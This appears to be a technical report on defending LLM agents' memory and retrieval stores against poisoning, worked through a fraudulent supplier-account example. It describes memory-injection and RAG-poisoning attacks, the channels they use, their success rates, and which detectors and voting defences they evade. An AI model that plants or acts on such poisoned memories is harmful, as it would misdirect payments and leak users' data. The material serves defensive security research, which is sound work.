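Source checks fail if an attacker changes the trusted source. Wang and colleagues' AuthGraph specifies which tool each important value must come from. For example, a flight code must come from the flight search, so AuthGraph blocks a false code planted in a hotel listing. But Wang and colleagues exclude attacks in which the flight search returns the false code. The payment contract depends on the register in the same way `check_payment` does.

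## Screening stored content and ranking it by source

PACT can trace an account number taken from one of the agent's own notes only if the note's record includes the original source. The best time to record that source is when a document or note enters the store. Screening at that point is also the first chance to keep hostile text out, although it usually misses plain false statements.

### How outsiders' text gets into memory

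Early research assumed that the attacker had a lot of access. In *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory or document collection. The planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store, and the agent retrieved them only when a request contained a particular phrase. For those requests, it retrieved them 82% of the time, and 63% of attacks achieved their full aim.

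Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, dropped that assumption. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker only has to ask the agent questions as an ordinary user. The wording of the questions leads the agent to save records that link one patient's number to another patient's data, so a later request about the first patient can return the second patient's prescriptions. The agent saved 98.2% of the malicious records, and 76.8% of attacks succeeded.

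The MINJA attack works because all users share one memory, and it works best when that memory is nearly empty. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent running GPT-4o-mini. The success rate fell from 62% with an empty memory to about 7% when the memory already held six genuine records. It rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three.

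More recent attacks don't require an account. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four channels through which text that an agent only reads can enter its memory. The last column below applies them to the invoice.

| Channel | What starts the write | How account 9043 could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | text tells the agent to save something | the email asks the agent to remember the new account |
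| Standing policy | the developers have told the agent to save useful information | the agent notes the new account as a supplier detail |
| Compaction | the conversation gets too long or ends, so the agent summarises it | the summary repeats the new account |
| Experience | the agent finishes a task and saves the method | the saved steps for paying this supplier include the new account |

An explicit instruction lets the outsider dictate what the agent saves. In the other three channels, the model selects what to save, so the outsider has to make the text look worth saving.

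Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks that use these channels. They tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Their "attack success rate" counts only whether the agent saved the planted content. OpenClaw saved it in 34% of cases on average and Hermes in 67%. Once saved, the content changed the agent's behaviour in a later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results suggests that about 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% of those on Hermes succeeded at both steps.

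Much of that difference comes from the agents' design, since both used the same model. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into every session automatically, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The gap was widest for invented facts that contained no instruction, which OpenClaw saved 8% of the time and Hermes saved 65% of the time.

Newer models remain vulnerable. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe an example email claiming that the user likes to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might leak every invoice from then on. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, adding one planted text to one tool result. The text reached memory in 61 to 99% of runs, depending on the memory system, and changed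 what the agent did in at least one later session in 15 to 46%. When another model tuned the text to each memory system, it changed the agent's later actions in 30 to 71% of runs.

Ordinary companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had found 50 different prompts that attempt this, from 31 companies, in links emailed over 60 days. The links open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, and are often behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted every attempt, whether or not an assistant saved the memory.

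Links put these prompts in the box where the user types, so an intake check that accepts the user's own messages as trusted would accept the prompts too. The software should treat text filled in by a link as web content.

### An intake procedure

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* lists four sources of new memories: user input, tool outputs, messages from other agents, and consolidation, in which an agent merges or summarises older records. A company that checks only user input leaves the other three open to poisoning. In separate guidance, AWS says companies overlook content retrieved from outside sources more often than any other input.

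An intake procedure for all of these sources can have five steps:

1. Identify the channel. Ordinary software, not the model, records whether the text came from the user, a company system, an email, a web page or another agent.
2. Attach a trust label that the writer can't raise. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, describes memory software in which a program can give a record a lower trust level than its own, but never a higher one.
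3. Screen the text for excessive length, wrong formats, passwords and injected instructions. Block what is clearly harmful, and hold doubtful text for a person to review.
4. Put the record in the right store, separated by user and by tenant (a customer organisation that shares the software with others).
5. Add the write to a history that reveals later tampering.

The second step needs care when the agent writes its own notes. Even if the agent is a trusted program, a note based on an email is no more reliable than the email. The note should therefore get the lowest trust level of anything the agent used to write it, as in PACT's rule for combined values. The same applies to summaries, because otherwise the email's claim would be treated as company knowledge after consolidation.

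Microsoft recommends that every memory carry its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. A note about the supplier might then look like this:

```
text:         "This supplier's account now ends in 9043"
source:       email in the supplier's name, received 3 March
trust:        untrusted
written by:   accounts-payable agent, working for the clerk
model:        name and version
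store:        accounts payable
written at:   3 March, 10:42
```

If the agent retrieves the note in June, the software can still use these fields to determine that the account number came from an email, but not whether the number is correct.

Giving each user a separate memory store limits how far a false memory can spread. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this in a demonstration on Amazon's agent platform so that a successful attack affected only one user. Microsoft advises companies to enforce the separation with access controls, because a model may not follow an instruction to leave other users' records alone.

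AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* does allow shared memory stores for information such as product details that every support agent needs, provided the company sets them up deliberately and decides who may use them. An accounts department would probably share its notes about suppliers. A false note would then reach every clerk in the department, but not the rest of the company.

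### What hashes and signatures can show

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing even one digit produces a different one. If the company stores a note's hash and recalculates it later, a mismatch shows that the note has changed. But an attacker who can edit both the note and the stored hash can avoid a mismatch by replacing the stored hash with that of the altered note.

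A keyed hash, or HMAC, prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation. AWS advises companies to calculate one when the agent writes a record and check it each time the agent reads the record. A digital signature uses two keys instead. The signer signs the record with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it. Both methods fail if an attacker gets the secret or private key.

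To protect a whole history, software can link the entries in a hash chain. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, calculate each new hash with SHA-256, a standard hash function, from three items joined together:

new hash = SHA-256(previous hash + signature on the request + result)

Because each hash depends on the one before, editing or deleting an old entry breaks every later link. The company should also keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, because removing the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

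| What happens | What the check shows |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a stored note from 1127 to 9043 | the keyed hash doesn't match |
| Someone deletes an entry from the middle of the history | the chain is broken |
| Someone without the key adds a note | the signature is missing or invalid |
| The agent saves the false account number from the email | everything matches |

The last row is the usual form of memory poisoning, in which a genuine record holds false content. The integrity check that AWS describes can detect only records that somebody altered after the agent wrote them, although AWS writes that such checks catch poisoning attempts before they influence decisions.

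Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected attacks in all six categories they defined, with no false alarms. Their example of a poisoned context is an invented line in the conversation history. The chain exposes this line because no authorised operation produced it. But if the agent's mailbox tool returns the fraudulent email, the chain includes it like any other result. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their methods don't verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

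AWS's memory service marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so after an attack, investigators can see what the agent had in memory on a given day and work out what to remove.

### Injection detectors and marked text

An injection detector checks a text before it reaches the store or the model and estimates whether it contains instructions aimed at the model. The simplest detectors look for fixed phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Others are small models trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text. They score each text, and the company blocks those that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary text. A large language model can also act as the detector, but it costs more to run.

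Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on the attacks in MPBench, separating attacks with telltale wording, such as "remember" or "from now on", from those that read like an ordinary fact, policy or work record.

| Detector | Attacks with telltale wording caught | Attacks that look ordinary caught | Harmless text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
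| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor, using a 70-billion-parameter model, did best but still missed more than half of the attacks that looked ordinary. Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning. This reduced CommandSans's false alarms from 45% to 9%, but all three detectors still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks.

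Marking lets untrusted text through but labels it. The software puts the text between special markers, or adds a character between its words, and tells the model to treat everything marked this way as information, not as instructions. This can help the model recognise a command hidden in an email, but it does not help it detect a false account number, because the number is information rather than an instruction.

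The markers also apply only to the original text. When the model summarises the email in a note, the note contains the claim without the markers, unless the software adds them back based on the note's trust label. In MPBench's email, Slack and web cases, the planted text came with a label, and the agent had instructions to treat it as untrusted external data. The agents still saved many of the benchmark's attacks, but Dash and colleagues did not compare labelled and unlabelled text, so their results don't show how much the labels helped.

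### False statements that contain no instructions

Karunanidhi measured how much damage plain false statements can do, using LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can answer questions about its past conversations with a user. Each question had its own memory of roughly 250 short exchanges, some of which contained the answer. The software retrieved the 15 best matches, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from those.

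For each of 120 questions, another model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it using the question's key words. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the model wrote that there were 15. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the store. The share of correct answers fell from 0.850 to 0.300.

The software screened every memory in four stages before storing it. Karunanidhi tested each stage separately on direct injections (typed by a user), indirect injections (arriving in other content), and harmless sentences that contain suspicious words.

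| Stages switched on | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + passwords and private data | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| + injection patterns | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| + language model | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The full screen caught 83.2% of indirect injections. (The paper's abstract pairs this figure with the 1.5% false-alarm rate, but its results table gives 3.5% for the full screen.) The injection patterns caught no indirect injections. All the detections before the language-model stage came from the check for passwords and private data, because many attacks contained text that looked like a password.

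The same screen rejected none of the 360 false memories. A sentence saying that the user has 15 playlists looks exactly like one saying 20, so a screen that checks only the text can't identify the false one. Karunanidhi argues that a better detector of this kind wouldn't help, since it would already need the correct answer. For the supplier's account, `check_payment` can look up that answer in the register.

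A stricter detector would also flag more harmless content. Two widely used detectors wrongly flagged 42.8% of the harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. An agent that used one of them might be unable to remember much of what its users told it about security.

The 1.2% figure understates the attack, because the attacker knew each question in advance and planted three false memories for it, all of which appeared among the 15 results every time. A real outsider would have to guess the questions, although one like "What is this supplier's account number?" isn't hard to guess. But Karunanidhi did not try to refine the false statements, so a more determined attacker could probably do better.

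### Ranking memories by source

If false memories get into the store, the software can still rank them below memories from better sources. Karunanidhi's system gives each memory a score. Leaving out terms for age, past usefulness and other details, the score is:

score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (source weight × trust)

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust is 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages, 0.7 for the user's own conversations in this experiment, and 1.0 for the highest trust level. The software's default weights were 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for source.

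A trusted conversation therefore gets a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. An untrusted memory can make up for this by matching the question better. Since each point of similarity is worth 0.60, the similarity gap it needs is:

0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175

The false memories reused the questions' wording, so they matched the questions 0.32 better than the genuine evidence did. The default weight was therefore too small to matter. Accuracy was 0.317, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.300 without ranking by source.

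Karunanidhi then raised the source weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. An untrusted memory now needed a gap of 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544. To see the effect, suppose a note based on the supplier register has a similarity of 0.50 to the clerk's question, and a note based on the email has 0.82:

| Weights | Score of the register note | Score of the email note | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
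| Default | 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.105 = 0.405 | 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.492 | email |
| Larger source weight | 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.245 = 0.470 | 0.45 × 0.82 = 0.369 | register |

In the experiment, the larger weight did push the false memories down, but accuracy recovered only partly:

| Test | Accuracy | Questions with a false memory ranked first | False memories among the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
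| Attack, no ranking by source | 0.300 | 100% | 20% |
| Attack, source weight 0.15 | 0.317 | 87% | 20% |
| Attack, source weight 0.35 | 0.475 | 2% | 8.8% |

This test favoured the defence, because the false memories were the only untrusted ones. Karunanidhi therefore built two more collections of memories. One still contained the 360 false memories, but 18.7% of its memories were harmless ones that had come through an untrusted channel. The other had no false memories, but the evidence needed to answer each question was untrusted.

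| Collection | Accuracy without ranking by source | Accuracy with source weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless untrusted memories and false ones | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| Untrusted evidence, no false memories | 0.858 | 0.042 |

The larger weight worked in the first collection because none of the untrusted memories were useful. It removed the false memories as well as harmless ones that would only have distracted the model, so Karunanidhi treats 0.700 as an upper limit on the benefit.

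In the second collection, the same weight excluded all the evidence for every question. An untrusted memory that matches a question perfectly scores 0.45. A trusted memory gets a bonus of 0.245, so it reaches that score with a similarity of only about 0.46. Once 15 trusted memories are that similar to the question, they fill all the places, even if none of them helps answer it. The model at least gave a "don't know" answer 96% of the time.

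An accounts-payable agent would often be in this position, because invoices, delivery dates and questions about late payments all come from outside. If the clerk asked when the supplier had promised to deliver, the agent might find nothing, even though the supplier's email was in its memory. An attacker could also exploit this by causing genuine information to arrive through an untrusted channel.

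Karunanidhi concludes that no source weight would work well in this kind of formula. The experiment tested only two weights and one similarity measure, so a weight between those two might do somewhat better. But the general argument is persuasive, because a weight that keeps false memories written to match the question from ranking high will usually do the same to accurate ones from untrusted sources, which match the question less well.

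The paper suggests reserving places by source instead. For example, the software could fill 12 of the 15 places with the best trusted memories and leave three for untrusted ones. Trusted memories would then keep their places however well the false ones matched the question, and the software could still include some untrusted evidence. Karunanidhi has not built or tested this.

Reserving places would keep honest evidence available, but the results suggest that the model would still need a way to choose between conflicting memories, such as comparing the passages. Without ranking by source, the false memories took up three of the 15 places, exactly as many as this example would allow. In the collection with harmless untrusted memories, the software still retrieved genuine evidence for 99% of the questions, yet the model answered only 32% correctly. With the larger weight in the original test,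 an average of 1.3 false memories per question remained, and accuracy was still only 47.5%. The software could also let untrusted memories inform an answer without letting them authorise a payment.

### Trust scores that a model assigns

While the labels in Karunanidhi's system describe where a memory came from, Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried to score how trustworthy each memory was. Their health-record agent gave every candidate memory a score from 0 to 1, based partly on a model's judgement of whether the answer was safe and relevant. Further checks looked for dangerous code and for wording that redirected one patient's number to another. They classed scores below 0.5 as low, 0.8 or above as high, and those in between as medium. Scores fell as memories aged, and the agent could ignore any memory whose score was below a threshold at retrieval.

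They ran 101 poisoned queries against the agent, using a different model each time for both the agent and the scoring:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Highest score among rejected memories | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Accepted | 0 | 82 |
| Score of accepted memories | none accepted | 1.0 |
| Poisoned memories accepted | 0 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the memory contained no poisoned entries only because it was empty, which defeats the purpose of having a memory. With Gemini, about two-thirds of the accepted memories were poisoned. These and the 28 harmless ones all scored 1.0, the highest possible score, so neither a retrieval threshold of 0.5 nor a higher one could have removed the poisoned memories without also removing the harmless ones.

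Both models are old, and newer ones may judge better. But the test also gave the defence help that a real company wouldn't have, because part of each score came from comparing the agent's answer with the dataset's correct answer. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the score measured the model's confidence rather than safety. They suggest using a database that the agent can't change to check any claim that one patient's records have moved to another number. A company can likewise use its supplier register to check a claim that a supplier has changed banks.

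## Checking retrieved passages against one another

A false statement in ordinary wording can pass every screen that reads one passage at a time. But a search usually returns several passages, and software can compare them. If nine passages support one answer and the tenth supports another, the tenth deserves a closer look, even if its wording raises no suspicion. Such comparisons work only if honest passages outnumber planted ones or the planted ones are measurably different.

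### How few planted texts an attacker needs

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) considered an outside attacker who can add texts to a collection but can't read it or query the model. For the attack to work, a search for the target question must return the planted text, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it.

With five planted texts per question, about 90% of attacks succeeded. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, 97% succeeded, even though the collection held 2,681,468 genuine texts. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model receives only the few passages that the search returns.

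Later attacks need fewer planted texts. *CorruptRAG*, described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses one per question. That text presents the false answer as a correction backed by newer data, much as the fraudulent email presents account 9043.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 behind seven defences. With ten planted texts per question, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 43% against Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over the defences. The researchers' own attack, whose planted texts resemble one another less, succeeded 62% and 55% of the time, respectively. Neither model was its maker's strongest, so these rates may overstate the risk for the best current systems.

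### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads ten passages together, one planted passage can affect how it uses the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only one answer. Software then combines the answers.

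If the question has a fixed set of possible answers, the software can take a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose the agent needs the supplier's account number, and the search returns ten genuine passages. Six, such as old invoices, contain the number 1127, and four contain no account number. Each planted passage supports 9043 and replaces a genuine one.

| Planted passages | Votes for 1127 | Votes for 9043 | No answer | Result |
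|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1127 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1127 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9043 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9043 |

The same counting gives a guarantee. Take only the honest passages that remain, and find the gap between the votes for the leading answer and those for the runner-up. If there are *m* planted passages, they can add at most *m* votes to the runner-up. The leading answer is therefore certain to win if:

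honest votes for the leader − honest votes for the runner-up > *m*

With three planted passages, the gap is 5 − 0 = 5, which is more than 3, so no wording in those passages could change the result. With five, the gap is 3 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Voting is harder when the model answers in its own words, because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards keywords whose counts fall below a threshold and has the model write a final answer from the rest. To certify a result, the software works out which keywords an attacker could push over or under the threshold, generates an answer for every combination of them, and records the worst one.

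Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages, one of them planted. With the model Mistral-7B, RobustRAG guaranteed correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news. On questions needing short written answers, the keyword version guaranteed correct answers to 38% of news questions and 26% of those from Natural Questions. Without an attack, the keyword version answered 71% of the short-answer news questions correctly, compared with 69% for the same model without the defence. When half the passages were planted, RobustRAG could not guarantee any correct answers.

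A company can't compute this guarantee for a live payment, because it doesn't know how many of the ten passages are planted. The calculation needs the correct answer and a set of passages known to be genuine, so it measures how well the method resists poisoning on test questions.

Answering from each passage separately also works badly when a question needs facts from several passages. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting more complex questions into parts.

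### Removing passages that are too alike

An attacker who plants most of the retrieved passages wins the vote. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, tried to remove the planted passages before the model answers. TrustRAG works in two stages:

1. Software sorts the passages into two groups according to their meaning. Several texts written to promote the same false answer tend to be unusually alike, so a tight group is suspicious. Before removing it, the software checks how much wording its passages share, to avoid discarding honest passages grouped with a single planted one.
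2. The model writes down what it already knows about the question. It compares this with the remaining passages, discards information that conflicts or is irrelevant, and chooses the source it considers more reliable for its answer.

Zhou and colleagues compared TrustRAG with RobustRAG on Natural Questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how the attack success rate changes as more of the retrieved passages are planted.

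| Planted share | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, first stage only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

RobustRAG failed, as expected, once most of the passages were planted. TrustRAG's first stage was weakest when 20% of the passages were planted, because that meant only one planted passage and no group of similar ones to find. The second stage stopped most of the remaining attacks.

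With both stages on, the model answered 83% of the questions correctly even when every passage was planted. The correct answers must have come from its training rather than from those passages. The questions came from Natural Questions, a public benchmark of general knowledge, and the model answered 70% correctly with no passages at all. A model couldn't rely on its training in this way for a small supplier's bank account number.

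### What the defences cost on clean questions

Jung and colleagues measured how much TrustRAG depends on the model's own knowledge. They ran the system without any attack and compared its results on two benchmarks: NeoQA, which asks about fictional events so that a model can't answer from memory, and HotpotQA, which is older and based on Wikipedia.

| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without passages | 3.3% | 37.2% |
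| Correct with passages, no defence | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| Correct with TrustRAG | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Passages that TrustRAG removed | 91.5% | 12.8% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nearly all the evidence, and the model did little better than with no passages. Changing the threshold for a tight group didn't help much, since accuracy stayed between 4.3% and 12.6%. Like the model on NeoQA, an agent that works with invoices can't answer questions without the documents, and a supplier's genuine invoices are also very similar to one another.

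*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports that TrustRAG also caused wrong answers on HotpotQA questions when no texts had been planted. The number of answers matching the false one an attacker would have wanted rose from 17 to 29 out of 100. TrustRAG cut that number from 96 to 32 with five planted texts, but it stayed at 60 with one. Zhou and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of only 18% for one planted text on HotpotQA, so the protection seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

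In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) reviewed 21 tests of defences against poisoned collections. Twelve didn't report how often the defence wrongly blocked content at the setting a company would use. In their own tests, TrustRAG's first stage wrongly removed about 24% of clean documents, and a defence that looks for contradictions between passages removed 42%.

Kumar and Sahaym also found that at least eight of the 21 tests used planted texts that were easy to spot because each one contained the target question word for word. When they deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's published texts, the search still returned 93% of them, but one published filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%.

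Jung and colleagues found the same weakness in a filter that removes any passage containing nearly the whole question. The table gives attack success rates on HotpotQA, first for GPT-5.4-mini and then for Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG: ten similar texts | CorruptRAG: one text | CamoDocs: ten varied texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for the question's wording | 9%, 2% | 6%, 2% | 76%, 72% |
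| RobustRAG | 52%, 47% | 32%, 62% | 61%, 56% |
| TrustRAG | 6%, 4% | 19%, 4% | 24%, 8% |

RobustRAG's poor result against a single planted text is surprising, since it was designed for this case. This may be because HotpotQA's questions usually need facts from two articles, so few genuine passages can produce the right answer alone, while the planted text contains a complete answer.

The defences also slow down answers. According to *ShieldRAG* (2026), RobustRAG makes 11 model calls per question and takes 3.4 times as long as ordinary retrieval, while TrustRAG makes 3 calls and takes about twice as long. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar slowdown for TrustRAG. For RobustRAG, they measured 11 to 12 times, while Xiang and colleagues reported 1.2 to 3.7 times. RobustRAG's calls are short and can run in parallel, so the delay depends on the hardware and software.

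### Comparing the reasoning behind related memories

Memories often contain advice or past decisions instead of facts, and a vote on their wording would reveal little. A memory telling the agent to handle urgent-looking emails first may be sensible for customer complaints and dangerous for a phishing email. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, therefore compare what the agent would conclude from each memory in the case at hand:

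1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request, four by default.
2. For each one, a model explains how the memory bears on the request. It then reduces the explanation to a chain of things and relations, such as "supplier → is paid at → account 1127".
3. The software scores how far each chain differs from the others and discards any memory whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. It saves the rejected chains in a separate store of past errors, which Wei and colleagues call lessons.
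5. Before the agent acts, the software compares its plan with those lessons. If the plan resembles one, the agent has to reconsider.

The lessons are meant to stop one error from causing others. Without them, an agent might save a bad decision as an example to follow, then retrieve it for the next similar task.

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard with GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They used two retrieval methods in the first three tests below. The ranges cover the results from these set-ups.

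| Test | No defence | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison on health records: attack succeeds at the retrieval stage | 100% | 0–2% |
| AgentPoison on health records: attack achieves its aim | 100% | 6–36% |
| AgentPoison on general questions: attack achieves its aim | 28–54% | 18–43% |
| MINJA on exam questions: attack succeeds | 66–67% | 23–26% |

The ICML 2026 abstract of *A-MemGuard* reports that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure fits the retrieval stage of the health-record test, but in two of the test's four set-ups, 36% of attacks still achieved their aim.

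The effect on accuracy in clean tasks varied. Accuracy on health records fell from 83% to 71% in one set-up and rose slightly in another. On general questions, it rose in three of the four set-ups. Removing the lessons lowered accuracy on clean health-record tasks from 64% to 38%, but raised attack success only from 36% to 41%. The lessons seem to have helped the agent with ordinary tasks more than they protected it from attacks.

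Retrieving more memories made the defence stronger. In one set-up, attack success fell from 42% with two memories to 4% with eight. This makes sense if most of the extra memories are genuine, which Wei and colleagues assume. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that breaks this assumption by filling the store with consistent false entries, so that they become the consensus and a genuine memory would be the outlier.

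A-MemGuard can also reject a true memory because it is new. Suppose three notes record payments to account 1127 and a fourth records a genuine change to another account. The fourth note's reasoning chain differs from the rest, so A-MemGuard discards the note. It might also save the correct new account as a lesson and make the agent reconsider every later payment to it.

### Signs of coordination in metadata

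Planted memories may also be detectable from how they entered the store. If an attacker adds several at once, the entries may share a writer and a session and have nearly the same timestamp. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, ICML 2026 workshop) describes a defence that checks each batch of retrieved memories for these signs.

MemShield's first tier doesn't read the memories at all. It calculates three numbers:

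- Timing: the share of pairs in the batch whose entries were written close together.
- Writers: 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries.
- Session: the largest share of entries with the same session label.

In one example, the agent receives the question "Could a vegan eat a Reuben sandwich?" and retrieves four memories. One writer added three of them within four seconds, in a single session, and all three support the false answer "yes". The fourth is an older encyclopedia entry. Three of the six possible pairs of memories are close in time, so the timing score is 3/6 = 0.5. The four memories have two writers, so the writer score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Three of the four come from the same session, so the session score is 3/4 = 0.75. A formula combines these scores into an overall score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the batch.

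If the first tier finds nothing, a language model separately estimates the probability that each memory is malicious. MemShield flags the batch if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a second threshold. The third tier accepts every batch that the first two let through.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, retrieval methods and datasets. These are the averages:

| Version | Poisoned batches caught |
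|---|---|
| Judge only | 38% |
| Metadata only | 99% |
| Both | 99% |

The judge contributed almost nothing to detection. With Mistral-7B it caught no attacks, because it gave even clean memories a probability near 1, which pushed the threshold up to 1. The metadata check did well because the planted memories were coordinated in the way it is designed to detect. MemShield caught 73% of the poisoned batches when the attacker varied the writers, and 47% when the attacker disguised all three signs.

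MemShield made 67.8% fewer model calls than a judge used on every batch. A company would probably see a smaller reduction in ordinary work, where nearly every batch is clean and would go to the judge. In the test, each combination had 60 poisoned batches and 30 clean ones, and almost all of the reduction came from the first tier stopping nearly all the poisoned batches before they reached the judge.

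Legitimate notes can look coordinated too. An accounts-payable agent may write four notes about a supplier in one session and be listed as the writer of each. The writer field should therefore contain the original source, such as a particular email or the supplier register, as well as the program that saved the note.

### The bound on clean batches wrongly flagged

MemShield sets the judge's threshold using split-conformal calibration, which limits how often the judge wrongly flags a clean batch. The company first runs the judge on *N* batches known to be clean. It then chooses a threshold so that at least a fraction 1 − α of their scores are at or below it, where α is the target error rate.

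With *N* = 30 and α = 0.05, at least 28.5 scores must be at or below the threshold, so the company uses the 29th lowest score as the threshold. If a new clean batch comes from the same kind of work as the other 30, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places when all the scores are ranked. The judge wrongly flags the batch only if its score is one of the two highest, which has a chance of at most 2/31, or about 6.5%.

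In general, the threshold is the *r*th lowest score, where *r* is at least (1 − α)*N*. The new score has to be among the top *N* + 1 − *r* of all *N* + 1 scores to exceed it, so:

chance of a wrong flag ≤ (*N* + 1 − *r*) / (*N* + 1) ≤ (α*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1) < α + 1/(*N* + 1)

For these values, the last expression is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 0.082, which is the bound Deshmukh and colleagues give. With 200 calibration batches, the bound would fall to about 0.055.

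The derivation assumes that the calibration batches and the new clean batch are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. Random batches from the same stable work would satisfy this. Thirty batches from a quiet week in March might not represent the end of the financial year, when the agent handles more corrections and unfamiliar suppliers. Changing the search method or the version of the judge can also change the scores. If someone has already poisoned the calibration batches, their high scores may raise the threshold and let later attacks through.

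Even when the assumption holds, the bound covers only the judge. The metadata check has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean batches, so together the two could wrongly flag about 13%. Deshmukh and Das write in the *MemShield* abstract that the complete system stays within the bound of 8.2%, but the slides show that it wrongly flags 9.6% of clean batches on average.

A judge can also satisfy the bound without catching anything. The judge on Mistral-7B did so easily because it never flagged any batch, including the clean ones.

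### One email against the old record

The fraudulent email is a hard case for all four defences. Suppose the search returns only the supplier's record, which contains 1127, and the email, which contains 9043.

| Defence | What it relies on | Result for the email |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | honest answers in a clear majority | one vote for each account |
| TrustRAG | several similar planted texts, or a model that knows the answer | no group to remove, and no knowledge of the account |
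| A-MemGuard | mostly honest related memories | two different chains and no majority |
| MemShield | at least two planted entries with shared metadata | outside its scope |

If the email were the only text retrieved, there would be nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard for its own tests, and when there is only one memory, its version skips the comparison and doesn't treat the memory as safe. A payment agent should do the same, because skipping the comparison gives it no reason to trust the account number.

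Adding twenty old invoices would give 1127 a large majority, but it wouldn't show whether the email is honest. The invoices are evidence of where the supplier wanted its money when it sent them. A supplier that really changed banks yesterday would have the same twenty invoices, and the vote would still favour the closed account. Giving newer texts more weight would help an honest supplier and a thief equally. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on dates, because attackers can manipulate them.

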